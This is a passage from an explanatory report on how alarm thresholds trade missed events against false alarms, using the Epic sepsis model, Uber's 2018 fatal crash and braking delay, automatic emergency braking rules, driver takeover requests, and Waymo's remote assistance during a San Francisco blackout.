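The 40% miss rate somewhat understates how many sepsis cases the system missed. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. Counting them as misses raises the miss rate to between 46% and 58%. Many of them were presumably getting close attention in an emergency department anyway, so the harm from the missing alert may have been small.

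### What a hospital trades when it moves the cut-off

Wong and colleagues report precision at only one level of detection, but the two-bell-curve model from the previous section can roughly estimate the results at other levels. The table below applies it to 1,000 visits at a hospital like Michigan's, where 41 patients develop sepsis and the sepsis model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it 82% of the time. At 60% detection, the estimated false-alarm rate is 15%, close to the measured 17%.

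| Sepsis cases caught | Cases missed | Patients flagged needlessly | Extra false alarms per extra case caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (40%) | 25 | about 60 | |
| 25 (60%) | 16 | about 140 | about 10 |
| 33 (80%) | 8 | about 310 | about 21 |

Each step catches about eight more patients, but the second step adds twice as many false alarms as the first. A hospital should lower the cut-off to catch 80% only if an early warning for one more patient is worth more than about 21 needless evaluations. The same calculation for MetroHealth gives about 23, because its lower base rate offsets its better detection.

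Whether 21 is an acceptable number depends on what the warning changes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, which would justify many needless checks if the alert brought treatment forward by several hours. The model's median lead over clinicians was several hours in Michigan, but only 1.4 hours at Emory. Both medians cover only the cases that the model caught, and an early warning speeds up treatment only if someone acts on it. Wong and colleagues measured how well the model predicted sepsis, not whether its alerts saved lives.

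A single cut-off can also produce very different error rates in different groups of patients. Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version of the model on 31,951 hospital stays at three Boston-area hospitals, using the cut-off of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Among patients over 69, the false-alarm rate was 32% and the miss rate was 33%. Among those under 34, the false-alarm rate was under 1%, but the model missed 65% of cases. The older patients had ten times the base rate of sepsis, so the expected-cost rule would also flag more of them. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid missing sepsis in young adults would still need a lower cut-off for them.

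### Repeated alerts and muting

These figures count each patient once, while a clinician may get many alerts about the same patient. In Michigan, the model produced a median of 93 scores per patient. Wong and colleagues therefore also checked whether each score above the cut-off was followed by sepsis within four hours. By this count, precision fell to between 2% and 4%, and clinicians would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one true case. Similarly, Tuttle and colleagues found 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted by patient, and 24 when they went through each stay hour by hour.

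Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by patient is misleading because it treats patients with and without sepsis differently. Their patient-level analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, but the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. False alerts that a sepsis patient set off days earlier therefore do not count. The hourly count, however, treats an alert nine hours before onset as false, even though a doctor might find it useful. The patient count is better for estimating how many cases the model catches, and the hourly count gives a closer estimate of the workload.

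Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals adopt some form of muting, in which further alerts about a patient are silenced for some time after the first. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's hourly ability to rank patients fell from 62% to 53%, barely better than chance. They suggest that patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, and that the mute then blocks the later alert that matters.

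That result probably overstates the danger, since a clinician who received an alert five hours ago has had some warning and may still be watching the patient. It also comes from one hospital group and an untuned model. But the risk is real if the clinician checked the patient after the first alert, found nothing and moved on. A hospital could reduce it by letting a sharp further rise in the score override the mute, so that staff get another alert when there is new evidence, not just because another 15 minutes have passed.

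## Uber's one-second delay on emergency braking, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay to stop the car from braking hard for hazards that did not exist. The delay took up most of the time left before the impact, though a delay of the same length would matter little on a hospital monitor.

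The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### How action suppression worked

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. In ordinary driving, the software steered and braked smoothly around whatever it detected. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so the second limit restricted how suddenly the brakes could come on. The car could brake harder than 7 m/s², as police tests at the site measured an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s².

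When the software detected an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. For one second, it withheld braking while it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the hazard remained afterward, the software braked up to its limits, but only if that would prevent the collision. If it would not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake as hard as it could just to make a crash less severe.

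Together, these rules could keep the car from braking hard at all. A car travelling at 45 mph needs 29 metres to stop at 7 m/s², so a stationary obstacle any closer than that is an emergency. During the one-second wait the car covers 20 metres. Stopping in the remaining 9 would require about 23 m/s², two and a half times what the Volvo could manage. Unless the obstacle moved or the car could steer around it, a crash that braking at 7 m/s² would only just have failed to prevent at the start of the second was unavoidable by the end. The software would then rule out hard braking because it could no longer prevent the crash.

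Uber's software delayed only for the hazards that required the hardest braking, whereas a hospital monitor could wait less for a deeper drop in oxygen. The reason was that a needless hard stop is worse than a needless gentle one, because the car behind may run into it. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The figures don't show how many of the 25 followed needless braking.

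### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
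| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way; suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way; suppression ends |

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its type. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. Unknown objects had no goal, so when it classified her as unknown, it predicted that she would stay where she was. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it mostly predicted that she would travel along her lane. None of these predictions had her walking across the road. Even a correct classification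 might not have been enough, because Uber had not included crossing the road as a goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only if it tracked someone consistently as a pedestrian.

The software planned to steer to the right of the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. Action suppression, the one-second delay on emergency braking, then ran until 0.2 seconds before impact, when the alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had looked up about a second before impact, and she turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

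A more sensitive emergency trigger would have made little difference before the last second and a half, because the software predicted no collision until then.

### What braking in that second would have done

The recorded speeds imply that the car covered about 22 metres in its last 1.2 seconds. The estimates below assume that it started braking at the start of that stretch instead of waiting, that it was already slowing at about 1 m/s² for a planned turn, and that the woman was in the same place when the car reached her.

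| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | about 31 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | about 22 mph |
| Up to 9 m/s², with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | about 13 mph |

Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 22 mph hits with about a third of the energy of one at 39 mph. Once the one-second delay had ended, even instant full braking could have slowed the car by only about 4 mph.

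The jerk limit mattered about as much as the delay. At 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed the whole 1.2 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because the software could not have avoided the collision within its limits and would still have slowed the car gradually. The alert would have sounded a second earlier, but the operator looked up at about that time anyway.

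These estimates leave out the extra time that braking would have given the woman to get clear, but Volvo's simulations included it. The XC90 had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when a crash is imminent. Uber had disabled both while its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between the two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

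The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the real car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which Volvo's pedestrian braking works. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy, and the Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In the simulations, Volvo's system began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so most of the difference in outcome came from how each system responded.

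### The other causes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to stop.

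The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators poorly, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. It had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom checked the footage. The checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. About five months before the crash, it also stopped putting a second operator in each car. The second operator had logged events on a laptop, and Uber decided that a simpler tablet let one person do both jobs, which allowed it to run more cars.

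The remaining contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because false alarms are normal in a system under development. But it objected to Uber combining the delay with the rule against braking to soften a crash, after the company had already removed other safeguards.

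The perception failure seems to have contributed most to the crash, since it turned an easy stop into an emergency. When the car was 243 feet away, 3.9 seconds before impact, it could have stopped with a deceleration of about 2.7 m/s², well below the emergency limit. Braking that gently for a false alarm does little harm, so better perception would have allowed earlier braking without the risk that the delay was meant to reduce. An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash too. Hard braking 1.2 seconds before impact was the last chance to prevent the crash and the least certain to work.

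### Why the delay looked cheap

If the operator handles nearly every real emergency, a delay does little harm and prevents many needless stops. In the expected-cost rule, an operator who catches a share h of emergencies reduces the expected loss when the car fails to brake from L to (1 − h) × L. Suppose that L is 1,000 times the loss from a needless hard stop, an invented figure. If operators catch 99% of emergencies, failing to brake is on average as bad as ten needless stops, and the car should brake when the probability of a collision exceeds about 9%. If they catch 66%, the share of time that Uber's operator was not looking down, failing to brake is as bad as 340 needless stops, and the threshold falls to about 0.3%.

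Even 66% is too high, because a person who is watching the road still needs time to take over. h also isn't fixed, since the NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing failures as automation becomes more reliable. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. A design that relies on the operator to catch the software's rare mistakes therefore needs them to act when they are least likely to be watching.

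An alert at the start of the one-second delay would have added little risk, because a needless chime does much less harm than a needless hard stop. Volvo's system uses this kind of double threshold, warning the driver first and braking only when a crash is closer. Frequent false warnings could still have caused alarm fatigue among Uber's operators.

Testing also tends to make such a delay look better than it is, because a developer can count needless stops as they happen, while emergencies that the operator fails to catch are rare. Uber's car was the one that hit something in only two of the 37 earlier incidents. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives false alarms as Uber's reason for the delay but no false-alarm rate, so it is impossible to judge whether the delay would have been worthwhile even with attentive operators.

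### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. It had shortened action suppression in stages and then removed it. The car now braked hard even when that could only make a crash less severe. Uber also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.

The software now kept an object's past positions when its classification changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on.

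Uber put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. If the person in that seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

Uber told the NTSB that needless hard braking had not increased after it removed the delay. This suggests that the delay was unnecessary with the new software, though it may have been necessary with the old. The new tests also ran on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, which gives a car far more time to recheck a hazard than it would have at 45 mph.

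### Phantom braking in production cars

In cars sold to the public, the more familiar complaint is the opposite problem, which drivers call phantom braking, where the car slows sharply for no visible reason. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. It closed the case on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

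Reports of unexpected braking had fallen sharply. TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026) gives NHTSA's figures as 300 reports when the investigation opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 so far in 2026. Tesla had released a software update in early 2022 to address the braking. NHTSA also found that the cars had stayed in their lanes and had not slowed enough to cause a rear-end collision.

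This is evidence that each false alarm did little harm, at least in these cars. It is weaker evidence of how often false alarms happened, because many drivers never file a report. As in most hospital studies of alarm settings, the figures cover only false alarms, so we can't tell from them whether the cars now miss more real hazards.

The federal rule on automatic braking tests for both errors. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking that also responds to pedestrians. The systems must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and brake for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

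The rule also includes two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadwork trenches. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car fails either test if the system adds braking of 0.25 g or more. These tests can catch a system that mistakes a common harmless object for an obstacle, but they cannot measure how often a car brakes unnecessarily in ordinary use. A car that did so once every 10,000 miles would almost certainly pass both tests, though a typical driver might experience it about once a year.

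The requirement to avoid collisions at high speed makes false alarms harder to prevent. With braking of 9 m/s², a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 30 mph can wait until about 0.7 seconds before impact to brake and still stop in time. At 62 mph it must start about 1.5 seconds before, when it is less clear whether the driver is about to brake or steer away. This may be part of why carmakers objected. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) quotes the head of the carmakers' trade association as predicting that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

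On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031 to comply with its automatic emergency braking rule, two years later than planned. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that, in preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and its dangers, which could give a better estimate of the harm from false alarms than complaints do. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

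Most new cars already have AEB, so the proposal mainly affects how well it must work. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (December 2026) reported that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit AEB to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the US. Until the rule takes effect, carmakers can largely decide how readily those systems brake.

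## Asking the driver to take over

In conditional automation, or Level 3, a car drives itself under set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the person in the driver's seat may read or watch a film. When the car approaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a takeover request, usually a sound with a message on a display, and the person has several seconds to start driving. Uber's operator in Tempe, by contrast, had to watch the road the whole time, as do users of Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. Driverless taxis send their requests to remote helpers.

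### How sure and how early

A designer has to choose how sure the car must be that it needs the driver, and how early it asks. The time budget is the time between the request and the car reaching the obstacle or limit ahead. At 100 km/h, an object 280 metres away leaves a time budget of 10 seconds. At that distance, the car may not be able to tell whether the object is a broken-down car or a sheet of plastic, and the object may move before the car arrives. If the car asks immediately, the driver has plenty of time but will often find that nothing was wrong. If it waits until the object is 80 metres away, most of the doubt will be gone, but the driver will have only about three seconds left.

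Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, measured how certainty grows as a hazard gets closer. Their detector uses microphones to hear cars hidden around blind corners. In the last second before a car came into view, it scored the car's sound higher than harmless background noise 92% of the time. Over the whole time the car was approaching out of sight, the figure was 70%. In effect, each amount of warning time has its own ROC curve, which gets worse as the warning time increases. Asking the driver earlier therefore means more false alarms, more misses or both, unless the sensors improve.

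The conflict mostly disappears when the limit is known in advance, as with a motorway exit, which the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) calls a planned event. The car can announce such an event a minute ahead with no loss of certainty. Drivers may still mistake a very early request for a false alarm, as Liang, Calvert and van Lint note in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of 100 articles. One remedy is to split the request into a quiet notice and a later, urgent alarm, much as Volvo's system warns before it brakes.

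### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. They measured takeover time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table gives the average differences between conditions compared within the same study.

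| Comparison | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 seconds |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 seconds |
| Request with sound instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 seconds |

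(The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies.)

Drivers who took a long time to take over may have been able to respond faster. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave participants little reason to hurry. Across all the studies, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Drivers use some of any extra time they get, so lengthening the time budget by two seconds may add less than two seconds of safety margin.

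The slowest drivers matter more than the average one when setting a time budget. In Zhang and colleagues' data, takeover times also varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier study in which non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, which took an average of only 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably company testers who were already watching the road, so their faster times do not show that simulator studies overestimate how long someone reading a book would take.

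Studies also differ on whether everyone can take over within 10 seconds. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues found that every participant switched off the automation in that time. Some of the 97 people in the Department for Transport's experiment, which used two simulators, took longer. The instructions may explain much of the difference. The simulator participants had 30 seconds, did not know of a 10-second limit, and were free to wait until they felt "ready and safe". At one of the two sites, they also had to say that they were ready before a researcher gave them control.

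### How much time is enough

In the experiments Liang and colleagues review, the recommended time budgets for a takeover are between 5 and 15 seconds. In 8 of the 11 experiments they list as examples, the recommendation was the longest budget tested or longer. Such experiments can show that a budget is too short, but not where extra time stops helping. In one of the other three, which tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, 10 seconds was judged acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover.

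In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the same three researchers had 57 people take over nine times each in a simulator. The car approached a crash site at 100 km/h and always asked them to take over 7 seconds ahead. Nobody crashed, but drivers braked harder and felt less safe in denser traffic. Drivers did best when they had 5 to 6 seconds left after taking control, which Liang and colleagues suggest as a target.

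The evidence for that target is weaker than it looks. The time budget was fixed at 7 seconds, so drivers with 5 or 6 seconds left were those who took over within 1 or 2. The result may only show that quick drivers also drove better, or that some situations made it easier both to take over quickly and to drive well. It also can't show whether having 8 seconds left would be better than having 6. Participants generally wanted more time. Their preferred time budget was about 6.1 seconds plus 0.86 times their takeover time, so someone who needed 3 seconds to take over would have preferred about 8.7 seconds.

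*It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) compared takeover requests made 18 seconds and 9 seconds before a possible collision, and found that the earlier ones led to safer responses. Because this experiment varied the time budget itself, it is better evidence that some drivers benefit from more than 7 seconds.

### Having control without knowing what is happening

A takeover starts when the driver touches the wheel or the brake, but the driver also needs situational awareness, which means noticing what is on the road, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The Department for Transport cites research in which drivers on real roads took about 3 seconds on average to take back control. In another study it cites, people watched videos of traffic on a three-lane road, then tried to reproduce the positions of the vehicles. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do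 this well, and at least 20 seconds to judge the vehicles' relative speeds.

That task is probably harder than most takeovers, because a driver who stays in lane behind another car doesn't need to know where every vehicle is. But Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite an on-road study in which drivers also needed at least 15 seconds before they looked at the road ahead as much as in ordinary driving.

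A fast takeover can be a sign that the driver is still distracted. In the Department for Transport's experiment, people who had been using a phone often took over quickly but kept using it while they drove. People who had been reading a magazine found it easier to stop. After a takeover request, participants rarely checked their mirrors and mostly looked at the road and the speedometer. A designer who set the time budget using only takeover time would count the phone users' fast takeovers as successes.

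Data from ordinary driving also suggest that danger can keep growing after the driver has control. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these 2,031 takeovers, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

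The takeovers didn't necessarily make matters worse. Drivers often intervene because a gap is closing, and it might have closed further if they hadn't. These drivers were also already supposed to be watching the road, and most acted without a request. In cases that involved braking or steering, 65.6% had begun to intervene before the system switched off. A driver who has just looked up from a film would probably need longer to bring the car back to safety, and the time budget has to cover this period too.

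### Needless and missing requests

A driver can't always tell a needless request to take over from a warranted one. Bazilinskyy and colleagues drove eight professional driving assessors through real Dutch traffic jams. The assessors sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road, while a hidden driver acted as the automated system. Experimenters issued 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, about nine an hour, some at random. When the assessors couldn't see a reason for a request, they searched for one. One said "maybe I missed something", and another wondered what he was doing wrong.

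A correct request can therefore look like a false alarm to the driver. This is more likely with early requests, because the hazard may not be visible yet. A designer who counts only the car's own errors will underestimate how many requests seem needless to drivers. Displaying the reason for each request would help and also show the driver where to look.

Experiments on trust vary the errors in the car's takeover requests. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) describes one in which each participant faced eight situations, such as a deer or a construction zone. One group got a valid request every time. In a second group, four of the eight requests were false alarms, and in a third, the car failed to issue four of the eight requests. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) uses the same design. Both cite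 earlier findings that false alarms and misses each reduce trust in automation.

The design is good for comparing the two errors because they are equally common and occur at the same points in the sequence. However, it provides little evidence of how a driver would react to a realistic error rate. Half of the requests in the false-alarm group were warranted, a much higher share than for most hospital alarms, and a session with eight requests can't show what happens after months of use.

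Less trust can help, because a wary driver is more likely to notice when the car fails to ask. In the experiment for *DeepTake* (2020), a system that predicts how drivers will take over, each trial mixed six valid requests with six false alarms and three misses, partly to keep participants from trusting the car too much. But a driver who has to watch for missing requests loses most of the benefit of conditional automation, and one who expects false alarms may hesitate when a request is real. Laboratory work on unreliable alarms supports this, though it can't establish how many seconds a driver would lose after a given number of needless requests. A designer needs that figure to know when an earlier request stops helping.

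The evidence on willingness to use these systems is less direct. The driving assessors took back control 43 times without being asked, often because the simulated system drove too slowly or left gaps that they thought would annoy other drivers. They also kept watching the road when they didn't have to. But they were experts thinking aloud during a short trial, and one said that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less. Some carmakers have recently paused their Level 3 systems, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work. Bazilinskyy and colleagues think that frequent takeover requests contributed, but this doesn't separate the effect of needless requests from the effect of frequent requests in general.

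### From a false-alarm budget to alarms per hour

Xu and Sankar set the cut-off of their microphone-based detector with a false-alarm budget, the Neyman-Pearson approach described earlier. The detector is meant to warn a driver about a hidden car, but a takeover request could use the same method. The budget limits the share of harmless moments at which the detector may raise an alarm. Because the detector makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, a budget of 0.01 would allow 360 false alarms in an hour with no hidden car.

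| Budget per decision | Wrong decisions allowed per hour | False alarms counted | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 360 | 6 | 58 |
| 0.02 | 720 | 11 | 107 |
| 0.05 | 1,800 | 27 | 262 |

One noise can affect several decisions in a row, and Xu and Sankar count the whole run as one alarm, so drivers hear fewer alarms than there are wrong decisions. If the detector used its full budget, each false alarm lasted about 0.6 to 0.7 seconds. To convert a budget into alarms per hour, a designer multiplies the budget by the number of decisions per hour and divides by the average number of decisions in one alarm. A detector that decided once a second could have the same budget and far fewer alarms, so a rate per decision means little by itself.

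Even the strictest of these budgets, 0.01, would be intolerable in everyday driving, because the driver would hear nearly one false alarm a minute. That is about seven times the rate of audible alarms per bed in the San Francisco intensive care units. Cutting it to one an hour would require a budget of about 0.0002, if the number of alarms kept falling in proportion to the budget.

The hourly figures are also very uncertain, because they come from only about six minutes (0.103 hours) of hazard-free audio. A single false alarm in that time counts as 9.7 an hour. For the budget of 0.02, Xu and Sankar give a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 214 false alarms an hour. They report that their method produced 42% fewer false alarms than an earlier detector with the same detection rate, but the counts were only 11 and 19. To show with 95% confidence that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm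 an hour, a tester would need about three hours of hazard-free audio with no false alarms.

An hour of this audio also differs from an hour of ordinary driving, because the recordings came from a stationary car at blind junctions, where drivers spend little of their time. If the detector ran only there, false alarms per stop would be a more useful measure. At a budget of 0.02, it raised 11 false alarms in 41 recordings averaging nine seconds each, or roughly one for every four stops. When the car was moving, its own noise interfered, and at the same budget the detector caught only 29% of hidden cars, compared with 88% when the car was stationary.

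Raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.05 caught 39 of 42 hidden cars instead of 37, and extended the average warning from 1.7 to 2.2 seconds before the car came into view. It also added 16 false alarms. There would be about 8 extra false alarms for each extra car caught if hidden cars approached at half of all stops, and about 800 if they approached at 1 in 100. Choosing between these budgets therefore requires an estimate of how often hidden cars approach. Recordings with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless stops can't provide that estimate.

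### When the driver does not respond

Some drivers will miss a request however early it comes, so the car needs a fallback. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the rules for automated lane keeping systems, a form of conditional automation for motorway-type roads. When the car issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, any film or game on the car's own displays must stop. According to the Department for Transport, the driver then has at least 10 seconds to take control. If the driver does not, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a safe stop. It can also begin one if the car or the system has a critical fault.

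For a planned event, the car must ask early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. The table shows the distance this requires if the car holds its speed for the full 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 metres | 35 metres | about 200 metres |
| 130 km/h | 361 metres | 163 metres | about 520 metres |

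A map can show an exit 520 metres ahead, but the car's sensors may not reliably identify an obstacle at that distance. If a hazard appears much closer, the car can't wait for the driver and has to start braking while it signals the driver to take over.

A reliable fallback makes asking late less harmful, because the car stops instead of crashing if the driver doesn't respond. For example, a car at 60 km/h might suspect that its lane is blocked 200 metres ahead. It can ask now, or wait until it is 5 seconds away and certain. In this example, the harm of a needless request counts as 1, a sudden stop in the lane as 50 and a crash as 1,000, and drivers always respond in time to the early request. These numbers, and the shares of drivers below, are invented.

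If the car has no fallback and 10% of drivers fail to respond to the late request and crash, the average loss from waiting is 100 when the lane is blocked. The car should therefore ask early when the probability of a blocked lane exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. With a fallback, the car has to start braking about 3 seconds after the late request, so more drivers, say 40%, will not respond before it brakes. But each failure now results in a loss of 50 instead of 1,000, so the average loss from waiting falls to 20 and the threshold for asking early rises to 1/21, or about 5%. The car can then wait for a better view of more of the doubtful hazards, which spares the driver some needless requests.

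This works only while the car still has room to stop. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it must start about 2 seconds before it would otherwise reach the obstacle at 60 km/h, and about 4.5 seconds before at 130 km/h. Stopping must also be reasonably safe. A stationary car in a fast motorway lane is a hazard, and the more harm a stop does, the closer the threshold gets to what it would be without a fallback.

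The fallback also doesn't protect a driver who responds too quickly. The minimal-risk manoeuvre is for drivers who don't take control, so it would not help someone who grabs the wheel after 2 seconds with a phone still in one hand. A longer time budget helps such drivers only if they use it to look around. A car could instead use a camera to check that the driver is watching the road before handing over control.

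The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but only if the car can change lanes during a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which should let it avoid stopping in a fast lane. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation, and the European Union has said it intends to make the regulation compulsory. In May 2026, the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* still gave the regulation as the approval standard for such cars. Some carmakers that paused their Level 3 systems plan to bring them back or go straight to Level 4, in which the car does not rely on a human to take over.

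## Waymo's requests for human confirmation in the San Francisco blackout, 2025

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. When a car's software can't determine what to do with enough confidence, the car can request help from a remote worker, which Waymo calls remote assistance. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent more requests than the remote workers could answer promptly. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion.

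### How remote assistance works

Waymo described the system in a letter of 17 February 2026, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to a shared pool, and an available helper trained for that kind of question answers it. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to which path to take around an obstacle. The car keeps control of steering and braking throughout and can reject the answer. Helpers do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo puts the average wait at "a matter of seconds", and the car usually resolves its question before a helper replies.

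A Waymo car may request human confirmation even when it could confidently proceed, which Waymo considers a useful extra layer of safety. Waymo deliberately set a low threshold for these requests, and many are false alarms as a result. This makes sense as long as answers are quick, because waiting a few seconds does almost no harm, while misjudging an intersection could kill someone.

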